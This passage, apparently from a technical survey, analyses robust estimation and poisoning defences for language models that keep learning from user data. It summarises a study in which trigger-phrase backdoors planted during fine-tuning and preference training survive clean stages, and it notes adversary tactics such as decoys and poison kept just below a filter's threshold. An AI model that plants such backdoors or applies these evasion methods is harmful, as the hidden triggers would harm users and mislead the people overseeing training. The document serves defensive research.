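Momentum works only if the same participants are hostile in every round. If the hostile group can change, the floor applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Otherwise an adversary could use new fake accounts in each round, leaving the trainer no history to average.

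#### Keeping a record of each account

Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, study how a filter can learn over time which sources to trust. In one example, a company asks the same users to rate a series of new features, and some of the accounts may belong to competitors. After each round, the company must estimate the average rating, and it cannot revise the estimate later.

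If the company filters each round separately, the error is of order √ε per round under bounded covariance. Kane and colleagues measure the total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is of order √T·√ε over T rounds. Their algorithm instead joins all of a user's answers so far into one long list of numbers and filters the lists. It starts by weighting all users equally and lowers a user's weight as their record looks more suspicious. The total error is then of order √ε·log T.

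The long lists help because consistent pushes add up faster than noise. Suppose a hostile account is two standard deviations off in the same direction every round, a deviation common enough among honest accounts in any single round to go unnoticed. Over 100 rounds, its deviations sum to 200, while the sum for an honest account has a standard deviation of 10 if the rounds are independent. The hostile account's sum is therefore 20 standard deviations out. Lowering an account's weight based only on single rounds would help little, because the adversary can make every round look Gaussian.

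In the drift example, this would matter a great deal. After 10,000 rounds without curvature, separate filtering allows a drift of 10. With a total error of √ε·log T, the drift is at most η·√T·√ε·log T, or about 0.9, ignoring constants. (The sum of T errors is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares.)

This method needs a very large number of users, at least proportional to the length of the lists divided by ε. The lists have T times as many entries as one round's data. With gradients compressed to 2,800 entries, 10,000 rounds and ε = 1%, that means about 3 billion users, all of them active in every round. The theorem also assumes that the honest distribution for every round is fixed in advance, but in training, each round's gradients depend on weights that earlier estimates produced. Kane and colleagues have algorithms whose error does not grow with T, but these need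 exponentially many users and independent rounds. The researchers leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do the same, even for Gaussian data.

#### Filtering a stream

A trainer may also be unable to store all the data that arrives. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that reads each point once and then discards it. Earlier methods with a dimension-free error needed memory of order d². The streaming filter needs only slightly more than d, and its error is still of order √ε under bounded covariance.

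The algorithm saves memory by storing filters instead of points. A filter can consist of a direction v and a cutoff, which together take about as much space as one data point. The algorithm estimates each new filter from fresh points that have passed all the earlier ones, and it needs only a few filters. But it requires more data, about d²/ε points instead of d/ε. For compressed gradients with 2,800 entries and ε = 1%, that is about 800 million points instead of 280,000.

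The method estimates one fixed mean from a long stream. It assumes that every point comes from the same contaminated distribution, so fresh points can replace old ones. A trainer could use it within one round, but its guarantee does not cover drift between rounds.

### Poison in several stages of training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that a model's weights can drift without a visible change in its behaviour. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights in two or three stages and poisoned some of the stages. The first stage was fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The later stages trained on people's preferences, either directly through DPO or through PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The poison taught the model to obey harmful requests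 that contained a trigger phrase.

After fine-tuning, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in all, was enough to make the model obey more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought this rate close to zero. But the backdoor had not gone. Poison in the later stage brought it back, and the combination could do more than either part alone:

| Model and stages | Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Triggered requests obeyed |
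|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuning then DPO | up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same | 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| Same | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| Same | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| Larger models, fine-tuning then PPO | 2% | 0% | near zero |
| Same | 2% | 5% | high |

With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect unless the fine-tuning data were also poisoned. On the smallest model, even poisoning both had little effect.

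Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between fine-tuning and DPO works better than using it all on one stage. The comparison is loose because the percentages refer to different datasets. The first-stage poison is 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22 examples, and the adversary gains only 7 percentage points over DPO poison alone. The PPO result is stronger evidence of interaction, since neither part works by itself.

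Inserting a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO stopped the later poison from reviving the backdoor from the first stage. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to remove and persisted into PPO. These experiments show that normal behaviour after a clean round doesn't prove that the earlier poison is gone. They cover at most three stages, each with a different training method, so they don't show what would happen over hundreds of similar rounds.

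### What an anchor buys

A trainer can create the missing curvature artificially by adding a pull towards weights θ₀ that they trust, such as those of a version trained before any user data came in. The pull has strength k, so each step moves the weights back by ηk times their distance from θ₀. Let a be the distance between θ₀ and the honest optimum. The recursion becomes

e(t+1) ≤ (1 − η(μ + k))·e(t) + η(b + ka)

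and the distance settles at

(b + ka) / (μ + k)

With b = 0.1, μ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the floor is 0.6 instead of 1. The anchor improves the worst case only if a is smaller than b/μ, meaning the trusted weights are closer to the honest optimum than the poisoned model would be without the anchor. The anchor also holds back honest learning, and would keep the weights 0.1 away from the optimum even without any poison.

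Anchoring helps most in flat directions. Honest data fit about equally well with any weights there, so the trusted weights are as good as any others, and a is effectively zero. The drift then settles at b/k, which is 1 in the example. Without the anchor, the drift could reach 10 over 10,000 rounds, and the trainer had to keep ε below 0.01% to limit it to 1. With the anchor, an ε of 1% is tolerable for any number of rounds. The trainer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the anchor pulls in every direction.

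Trusted data give less protection of this kind. If a fraction p of every batch comes from data the adversary can't alter, the error in the gradient falls to (1 − p)b, so half trusted data would halve the floor. But trusted examples add curvature only in the situations they cover, and if they don't contain the trigger, the directions that affect it stay flat. Trusted data also give the filter a fixed baseline.

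A trainer can also set a hard limit on how far the model moves from its trusted weights. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) analyses training with inaccurate gradients in which any step that would leave an allowed region ends at the region's nearest point instead. If the region is a ball of radius r around the trusted weights, the model always stays within r of them. If the loss is convex and its honest optimum lies inside the ball, a gradient error of at most b raises the loss of the averaged weights by at most 2rb, which is 0.1 when r = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The limit also prevents the model from learning anything from honest users that would take it outside the ball.

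Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an adversary who sees the weights after every update and uses them to choose the next poisoned point. Earlier guarantees covered only adversaries who poison the data once, before training. The new method computes an upper limit on the long-run average harm this adversary can do, then sets the strength of the defence by weighing that limit against the model's performance on honest data. The defence can be a pull towards fixed weights or added random noise. When the model only estimates a mean and is pulled towards zero with strength k, the estimate settles at the average of the incoming data divided by 1 + k. The pull therefore shrinks the poison's influence and the honest signal by the same factor. Bose and colleagues have worked out the limit only for estimating means and for linear classifiers.

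All these defences depend on the anchor staying fixed. If the trainer replaces θ₀ with the newest version every 1,000 rounds, each new anchor includes the drift from those rounds. In a flat direction, with k = 0.1, each replacement can add as much as 0.63 to the drift, and the total again grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

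## Does user input meet the assumptions?

An anchor limits how far a model drifts, but the error in each round still depends on whether the data meet a few conditions. The theorems assume that honest data come from one distribution with bounded variance, that the adversary controls a small, steady share of the data, that most users are honest, and that the data points are independent. Real users violate each assumption to some degree, and some violations matter much more than others.

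### Honest users who disagree

People want different things from the same model. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, which some people would complete with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams. Collecting more text from each person would not remove the difference, because they really disagree.

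Disagreement alone doesn't break the theorem behind the spectral filter. If the trainer draws interactions at random from all honest users, these follow a single distribution, which is a mixture of everyone's habits. Its variance in any direction is

σ² = σ_w² + ζ²

where σ_w² is the variance among one user's own interactions, averaged over users, and ζ² is the variance between the averages of different users. The filter's error is still of order σ√ε, only with a larger σ.

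Disagreement between users does more harm to methods that try to push the error below this level. Worker momentum averages each participant's gradients over many rounds, which shrinks σ_w but doesn't change ζ. In the previous section's example, momentum lowered the drift's floor from 1 to about 0.1. If a quarter of the variance came from differences between users, the floor would fall only to about 0.5.

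No method can avoid this, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. For any algorithm, they can find a set of honest users on whom its excess loss is at least of order

εζ²/μ

where μ is the curvature of the loss. The bound contains neither the number of gradients nor the length of training. An account with unusual data may belong to an adversary or to an honest person with specialised needs, and the trainer can't tell which. In the earlier example of bounded covariance, 99% of the points lay at 0 and 1% at 10. If each point is now the average of one user's data, a million further interactions per user would confirm that 1% of users are at 10, but not that they are genuine.

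Models flexible enough to fit every honest user at once are an exception. At the best weights, each honest user's gradient is zero, so honest gradients become more alike as training goes on and hostile ones become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues express this as a condition that the variance between users is at most B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient. If B² is below 1/(60cε), where c describes the quality of the aggregator, the error goes to zero with enough training. At 1% contamination and c = 1, B² must be below about 1.7. The condition fails if two people complete the same sentence differently and the model can't tell them apart.

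Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow both kinds of disagreement. They assume that the variance between users is at most

G² + B²·(length of the average honest gradient)²

and prove that the breakdown point is then 1/(2 + B²) instead of one half. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, one user's data pull it towards zero with a gradient of θ, and another user's data have no bearing on it. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, so B² = 1 and the breakdown point is one third. For convex losses, B² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any single user's loss. If L is ten times μ, this limit is 19, and a trainer who knows nothing more can count on a guarantee only below 4.8% contamination.

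Below the breakdown point, the excess loss in the worst case is at least

(G²/8μ) · ε/(1 − (2 + B²)ε)

At 1% contamination, raising B² from 0 to 19 increases this by only about a quarter. At 4%, it increases it almost sixfold.

Robust aggregators can harm honest minorities even when there is no adversary. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants who held different data, and made some digits much rarer than others. When they aggregated with medians, the model learned only the two or three most common digits. In a second test, on balanced data, five of 25 participants copied everything that one honest participant sent. The copies gave that participant's data more weight, and no filter can single them out because each matches a message that an honest participant sent.

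| Aggregator | Accuracy, rare digits, no adversary | Accuracy, five of 25 copying | The same attack, pairs averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The last column shows a remedy called bucketing, in which the server averages participants' inputs in random groups, here pairs, before it applies the aggregator. On average over the random groupings, pairing halves the variance between the inputs, but one hostile participant spoils a whole pair, so the share of bad inputs can double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that some groupings don't reduce the variance at all, and the adversary can do the most damage in those rounds.

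### Heavy tails

The bounded covariance assumption requires σ to be finite, but measurements of gradients in language models suggest that it may not be. The usual measure of how heavy a distribution's tail is is the tail index p, where the chance of a value above t falls as 1/tᵖ. The average of any power below p is finite and the average of any higher power is infinite, so the variance is infinite when p is below 2.

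*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports gradient noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian in every layer of nanoGPT, a small language model, both at the start of training and after 4,000 steps. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports measurements consistent with an index of about 1.5 for a model with 70 million weights trained on 1.4 billion tokens of educational web text. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives lower estimates, between 1.18 and 1.27, for one group of weight matrices in a model with 287 million weights.

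The argument that produced the √ε limit also shows what heavy tails cost. If the trainer knows only that the average of |x|ᵖ is at most 1, an adversary can hide a fraction ε of the data at a distance of ε^(−1/p) without violating the assumption. This shifts the mean by ε^(1−1/p). The table ignores constant factors:

| Highest power with a finite average | Error at 1% contamination | Contamination rate that keeps the error at 0.1 |
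|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.0001% |

The measured indices may make the problem look worse than it is, because the estimates for the 287-million-weight model pool many coordinates of the gradient. If each coordinate were Gaussian but some varied much more than others, the pooled values would still have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

*On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) shows that gradient noise cannot be strictly heavy-tailed when a trainer samples from a finite dataset, because finitely many gradients always have a finite variance. This guarantee helps little, because the variance depends on the most extreme examples and can still be large. With a tail index of 1.5, the variance of n data points is typically of order n^(1/3). For a million points that is about 100, so σ is about 10, and it keeps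 rising as the trainer collects more data.

A trainer can make the variance finite by clipping extreme gradients. Clipping at a distance of order ε^(−1/p) achieves the errors in the table, but it reduces the influence of honest users with rare data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the heavy tails in language data to most ways of completing a sentence being rare, so clipping would weaken the influence of much of what is distinctive in the data. All three sets of measurements come from pretraining fairly small models on ordinary text. It is unknown how heavy the tails are when a trillion-weight model learns from user ratings.

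### Counting accounts or messages

A contamination rate is a share of something, and for user data it matters a great deal whether that something is accounts or messages. Suppose a fraction a of all accounts are fake, and each sends k times as many messages as an honest account. Their share of the messages is

ka / (ka + 1 − a)

If 1% of accounts are fake and each sends 30 times as many messages as a real account, the fake accounts supply 23% of the messages. At 99 times as many, they supply half, and no estimator that treats all messages alike can protect the model.

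Such volumes are realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba, according to a news report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Their traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account per day.

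These are one company's accusations against its competitors. The accounts were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, and nothing in the reports suggests that they tried to poison Claude. But the figures show how much traffic a single organisation can send. Three million exchanges a day would be 1% of traffic for a service that handles 300 million a day, and 23% for one that handles 13 million.

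The share of bad data may also vary over time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, one of the three companies redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. At the peak rate in the Alibaba case, an adversary could send 625,000 exchanges in five hours. If a smaller product's honest users supplied a million interactions per round, those exchanges would make up 38% of the round's data, even if the adversary's share over the whole year were tiny.

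A trainer can respond by limiting how much each account contributes. If every account contributes equally, the adversary in the first example is back to 1%. The adversary then needs more accounts rather than more messages, and accounts seem easy to get. One network that Tom's Hardware describes ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with ordinary requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) describes another case, in which 5,380 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. The requests came from real customers whose prompts the companies had passed on to Claude, and each account sent only about six a day, so neither the content nor the volume of such traffic would look strange.

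According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts. A hundred thousand accounts would be about 1% of a product with ten million users. The article also describes a black market in stolen bank cards and hijacked accounts. An adversary who takes over a real person's account can replace that person's data, which is another reason to plan for strong contamination.

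### When one user supplies all the data

Robust estimators work because good data outnumber bad data. But some systems update a model during a single conversation, using only that user's messages. The contamination rate is then 0% if the user is honest and 100% if the user is hostile. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that updating on a single user's session weakened safety behaviour in all four models they tested.

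How far the damage spreads depends on what happens to the update. If the system discards it when the session ends, only the person who caused the damage is exposed to the altered model. If a company pools updates from many sessions into a shared model, each session is one contribution among many and the usual theorems apply again. A small team that shares one adapted model falls between these cases. In a team of nine where everyone contributes equally, one hostile member supplies 11% of the data, and five would supply a majority.

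Honest users can also supply a large majority of the data overall but a minority of the data on one subject, as with examples that contain a backdoor's trigger. If 0.5% of honest data concern a rare programming language, an adversary who controls 1% of all data and devotes all of it to that language supplies 67% of the examples about it.

### Campaigns and fashions

The spectral filter requires a stable sample of honest points. Independence is the usual way to prove that a large sample is stable, but the filter does not strictly require it. If the same events influence honest users, a large sample is less reliable than its size implies.

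Suppose 1% of the variance in honest gradients comes from something that affects everyone in the same week, such as a new version of a popular library. The average over n users then has a variance of

0.01σ² + 0.99σ²/n

With a million independent users, the typical error would be 0.001σ. With the shared influence, it is 0.1σ, about as large as the error from 1% poisoned data, and adding more users would not reduce it. Whether this counts as an error depends on the trainer's goal. A coding assistant should probably follow a lasting change, but not one that programmers will abandon a month later.

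When only some users have adopted a change, the filter may remove their data. If 5% of programmers switch to the new library, their gradients may all point in the same direction, and the filter may treat them as bad data, as it did with real people in the genetic data.

Honest users also have lasting preferences, which weakens the defence of keeping a record of each account. In the previous section's example, a hostile account that was two standard deviations off in each of 100 rounds stood out by 20 standard deviations in total, provided honest accounts varied independently from round to round. But if a quarter of an honest account's variance comes from lasting preferences, the standard deviation of its total over 100 rounds is about 51 instead of 10. The hostile account's total of 200 is then only four standard deviations out, and an adversary who pushed half as hard would be only two standard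 deviations out and look ordinary.

Coordination among hostile accounts is less of a problem for the theory, because the theorems for strong contamination require only a limit on the share of poisoned data. Coordination weakens the guarantee only in models where each participant turns hostile independently with probability ε, because a coordinated group can arrive all at once.

Coordination can even help the defender. Anthropic reported synchronised usage, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. A filter that uses only gradients does not have this information.

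A disinformation campaign can also change what honest users post. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe campaigns that like and share real users' posts that agree with their message, so that those users post more of the same. These posts count as honest data because the adversary did not write them, but they shift the honest distribution. None of the contamination models covers this shift, and even after perfect filtering, the estimate would be of the wrong mean.

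### The argument that large models cannot be secured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a large model trained on user data cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. They support this with a theorem about estimating means and the claim that training a large model is unlikely to be easier.

In the theorem, N users each send a vector of length at most Δ, and f of the users are hostile. Suppose N − f of the vectors are identical and lie at −Δ along some line, while the other f lie at +Δ on the same line. There are two possible explanations:

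- The f outliers are hostile, and the honest mean is −Δ.
- The outliers are honest, and f of the users at −Δ are hostile. The honest mean is then 2fΔ/(N − f) further along the line.

The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least

fΔ/(N − f)

in one of them. This is about εΔ when ε is small. The proof is correct, holds for every algorithm, and uses the same two-explanations argument as the other lower bounds.

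The alarming error figures come from the choice of Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with d = 10¹² weights and one hostile user in every thousand, and take Δ to be of order √d, or one million. The error is then at least about 1,000, and the squared error at least about a million.

Vectors that vary by about 1 in each of d directions typically have a length of about √d, but in the proof all the disagreement lies along a single line. If the outliers are honest, the variance of the honest data along that line is about 4 billion. If the variance were at most 1 in every direction, the unavoidable error at this contamination rate would be of order √0.001, or about 0.03. The example is therefore a case of the familiar σ√ε limit with a very large σ.

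The large σ could be realistic, though, because real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. If the average squared length of a user's vector is d and the effective rank is 28, as in the fastest-falling case considered earlier, the largest variance is d/28, or about 36 billion, which is more than the theorem requires. Whether the bound applies to a real model therefore depends on the effective rank of users' gradients.

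The effect of an error of 1,000 also depends on the size of the signal. Each user's vector in the example has a length of a million, a thousand times the error. If honest users mostly agree, their average is nearly that long, and the error hardly matters. If their gradients mostly cancel, the average may be shorter than 1,000, and the adversary could determine the direction of the update. Cursor needed large batches to see any progress, which suggests that user feedback is closer to the second case.

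The theorem about means is extended to whole models by analogy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that if each user's loss is the squared distance between the weights and that user's vector, the best weights are the mean of the vectors. A method that secured every learning problem would therefore also secure mean estimation, which the theorem shows is impossible. But a company has to secure only one learning problem, which can be much easier than the hardest in its class. Also, many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same answers, so an error in the weights isn't necessarily harmful.

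They also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much damage as poisoned gradients, which would mean that an adversary with access only to the chat window is at little disadvantage. The proof covers linear and logistic regression with a personalised model for each user, and it relies on convexity, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

One premise of the argument weakens its conclusion. El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that large models work best when they memorise their training data, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error from disagreement disappears when a model can fit every honest user's data. This exception does not cover users who contradict each other, such as the tennis fans, and a model that can memorise all the honest data can also memorise the poison. The theorem thus leaves room for an adversary wherever honest people really disagree, but it does not show that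 a large model must be insecure everywhere.

### Judging accounts instead of messages

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure when users are alike, most are honest, and each supplies enough data. Researchers who study learning from batches calculate how much a trainer gains in that case. Each batch holds one user's data, and the adversary controls a fraction ε of the batches. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, trace the subject to a 2017 paper by Qiao and Valiant on estimating the probabilities of a set of outcomes.

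Suppose every account supplies n interactions. If honest users all follow the same distribution, the average of one user's data has a standard deviation of σ/√n instead of σ. Poison can hide only within this narrower scatter, so the error falls from order σ√ε to order

σ√(ε/n)

With 100 interactions per user and 1% of accounts hostile, the error is 0.01σ instead of 0.1σ.

Ng and colleagues derive the smallest possible error for the mean of a single number when the honest data have a finite average v-th power. Apart from logarithmic factors and the separate cost of a privacy protection they also study, the error due to contamination is the larger of

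(ε/n)^(1−1/v) and ε/√n

For data with infinite variance, the gain is smaller. The table shows the error at ε = 1%:

| Interactions per user | Fourth power finite (v = 4) | Variance finite (v = 2) | Heavy tails (v = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With a tail index of about 1.5, as in the 70-million-weight model, 100 interactions per user reduce the error by a factor of only 4.6, the cube root of 100.

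Disagreement between users also limits the gain, because the variance of one user's average is ζ² + σ_w²/n, and the first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If 10% of the variance comes from differences between users, 100 interactions per user lower the error from 0.1σ to 0.033σ, and unlimited interactions lower it only to 0.032σ. Ng and colleagues report that Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2026) have extended batch learning to high-dimensional data and to honest users whose means differ somewhat.

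Users also differ greatly in how much they write. For Gaussian data, Ng and colleagues find that the best possible error depends almost entirely on the most informative group of users, and that in some cases a trainer can ignore nearly all the other data. Without the privacy constraint, the most informative users would tend to be the heaviest ones. The result assumes that each user is equally likely to be hostile, however much they write. But the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported were mostly very active, so a trainer who relied on the heaviest users might select many of them.

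A group at Meta reached a similar idea by experiment in 2022. They studied chatbots that learn from public conversations in which some users are trolls who deliberately teach the bot to be offensive. Methods that judged each user by all of their messages generally worked better than methods that judged each message separately, because a troll tends to misbehave more than once.

Grouping by account also limits an adversary with 1% of the accounts to 1% of the votes, however many messages those accounts send. But this protection depends on how well the company controls who can open an account. With ten million honest accounts, 100,000 fake ones would hold about 1% of the votes, and ten million would hold half.

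## What can still be guaranteed if the contamination rate is unknown or above one half?

The operator of a self-updating model cannot observe its contamination rate ε, because poisoned interactions carry no label and counting suspicious accounts or messages gives only a rough idea of their share. Yet several of the methods need a value for ε before they can run.

### Guessing the rate

In experiments with SEVER, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the contamination rate ε to decide how many examples to remove. For regression, they ran four rounds and removed the highest-scoring ε/2 of the data in each, or 2ε in all. For the spam filter, they ran two rounds and removed a total of ε/s of each class, where s is the smaller class's share of the data. They divided by s in case the adversary had put all the poisoned emails in the smaller class. If that class makes up a quarter of the emails, this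 removes four times as many emails as the adversary planted.

Suppose a trainer applies the regression rule to 100,000 examples, of which 2,000 are poisoned. The table is based on the assumption that SEVER ranks the examples perfectly, so that it removes all the poisoned ones before any honest one.

| Assumed ε | Examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Honest examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
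| 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% (correct) | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

Underestimating the contamination rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the first row, poison still makes up 1% of the remaining data, and because the rule stops after four rounds regardless of the gradients, nothing limits how far that poison can move the weights. An adversary could plant 1,000 crude decoys to use up the removals and do the damage with the other 1,000 poisoned examples.

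Overestimating the contamination rate does limited harm. If the honest gradients have variance at most σ², losing a fraction δ of them moves their average by at most σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). This bound is 0.14σ for the 2,000 examples lost in the third row and 0.47σ for the 18,000 lost in the last. The second figure is more than three times the unavoidable error from 2% poison, which is about 0.14σ ignoring constants, so a very cautious trainer could do more harm than the adversary.

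Even a trainer who knew exactly how much bad data an adversary had planted would not know the contamination rate ε, because ordinary data also contain errors. In the drug experiment, at small poisoning rates, all the defences gave a lower test error than training on the original, unpoisoned data. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers that the defences removed.

Stopping the filter at a variance threshold, as in SEVER's theorem, avoids the need for ε, but the trainer then has to know σ. If their value for σ is three times too high, the largest average gradient that the poison can hide triples, from 0.5σ to 1.5σ at 2% contamination. If their value is too low, the filter may never stop. SEVER's threshold of about 12σ² leaves some room for error, but if the trainer's σ is a fifth of the true value, the threshold is only about half the honest variance. For Gaussian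 gradients, the filter would have to cut off about 17% of the examples to bring the variance in one direction below that. After ten perpendicular directions, about 15,000 of the 100,000 examples would remain, and after 60, about one.

When the trainer knows the honest variance, a wrong ε matters much less. Anderson and Phillips fixed the true contamination rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. Most estimators, including the spectral filter and quantum entropy scoring, had nearly the same error throughout. The filter uses the assumed rate only to add some slack to its threshold. Quantum entropy scoring uses it to set how many points each pass removes, but not the number of passes. The one exception, PGD, did well when the assumed rate was too high and badly when it was too low.

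Those results may understate the damage an adaptive adversary can do. Without the allowance for small samples, the filter's threshold is 1.14 if the assumed contamination rate is 1% and 2.07 if it is 46%. Poison that makes up 20% of the data can stay just below the threshold and shift the average by up to 0.29 at the lower threshold and 0.56 at the higher one.

### Estimating without the rate

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, found a way to remove the guess altogether. They start with any estimator that takes an assumed rate β and has an error of at most f(β) whenever β is at least the true rate. For the spectral filter under bounded covariance, f(β) is of order σ√β. The method has three steps:

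1. Run the estimator with a series of assumed rates, for example 48%, 24%, 12% and so on, halving each time.
2. Draw a ball around each answer, with radius f(β).
3. Choose the smallest β whose ball touches the ball of every larger β, and output its answer.

Suppose the true rate is 1%. The estimator's guarantee holds for every assumed rate of 1.5% or more, so all those balls contain the true mean and touch each other. The method therefore chooses 1.5% or a smaller rate. If it chooses 0.75%, the guarantee does not apply, and the adversary may have influenced the answer. But the 0.75% ball must still touch the 1.5% ball. With σ = 1 and f(β) = √β, the two radii are 0.09 and 0.12, so the two answers are at most 0.21 apart. The 1.5% answer is within 0.12 of the truth, so the chosen answer is off by at most 0.33.

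In general, the error is at most 3f(β), where β is the smallest assumed rate that is at least as high as the true rate. Ten runs cover every rate from 48% down to 0.09%. If the trainer instead picks a point that lies in as many of the balls as possible, starting from the largest, the factor falls from 3 to 2. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the answers can do better. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) uses this result to relate learning a whole distribution when the contamination rate is known to learning it when the rate is unknown.

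The method requires the trainer to know f, which means knowing σ. If both σ and ε are unknown, no method can achieve an error of order σ√ε. Suppose 90% of the observations are at 0 and 10% are at 21. If an adversary planted the outliers and every honest point is 0, then σ = 0 and the correct answer is 0. If all the data are honest, then ε = 0 and the correct answer is 2.1. The error would have to be zero in both cases, but the trainer cannot tell which case holds without outside knowledge of at least one of σ and ε.

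A trainer could apply this method to the average gradient at each training step, using about ten times as much computation as filtering once. Jain and colleagues leave open how to extend it to regression or to gradient descent as a whole.

### Accurate but not certified

This method gives a trainer a good estimate but no valid error bar. The error is at most 3f(β) for a rate β that the trainer cannot identify, and the rate that the method chooses may be lower than the true one.

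Statisticians express such an error bar as a confidence set, a region calculated from the data that contains the true value with, say, 95% probability. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, work out how small this region can be for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction under Huber contamination. If the trainer knows ε, its diameter is of order √(d/n) + ε, the same as the error of the best estimate. If the trainer knows only that ε is at most 5%, an estimate can still reach that accuracy, but the smallest possible diameter is of order

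1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

leaving out a term that depends on the required probability. The first part remains even if the data contain no poison at all.

Clean data can look almost the same as contaminated data with a different mean. For example, if one-dimensional data have an honest mean of 0.013 instead of 0, an adversary who adds 5% poison in the right places can make them match a standard Gaussian almost perfectly out to four standard deviations. The difference appears only beyond that, where a Gaussian places about one point in 16,000. If the honest mean is 0.0064, the adversary can match the Gaussian out to eight standard deviations, and only about one point in 10¹⁵ lies further out. A trainer with 10¹⁵ clean points therefore has an average that is accurate to about 0.00000003, but can't rule out a true mean about 0.006 away.

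The same holds in many dimensions. With 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions, n/d is 10,000. Four times as many points would halve the sampling error, but halving the first part of the diameter would require raising n/d to the fourth power, which takes 10²⁰ points. In practice, the trainer can assume the worst case of 5% contamination, which gives a radius of about 0.07 plus the sampling error, and accept that cleaner data will hardly shrink this radius.

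Computing the best region is also slow, because it requires a check in every direction. A statistical-query algorithm that achieves a diameter of order 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows as d raised to a power proportional to m. The paper gives an algorithm that roughly matches this limit by searching for weights on the data that make all moments up to degree m agree with those of a Gaussian. If the power is exactly m, then m = 4 would take about 6 × 10¹³ samples, even for gradients compressed to 2,800 entries.

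Weaker assumptions can make certification impossible. Suppose the trainer knows only that the honest data have variance at most 1 and that the adversary can replace up to 5% of the points. If every observed point is 0, the data may be clean, with a mean of 0. But the adversary may also have moved 5% of the honest points from 4.47 to 0, in which case the honest mean is 0.22, and no amount of data can distinguish these cases.

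So an operator cannot tell from the data alone that little of it is poisoned. Any upper limit on ε has to come from other information, such as how the company verifies accounts.

### When most of the data are poison

At contamination rates of one half or more, an adversary can invent a false population that is as credible as the real one, so no single estimate is guaranteed to be accurate. A product can face this problem even if its overall contamination rate is low, for example when an adversary sends most of the data about a rare programming language.

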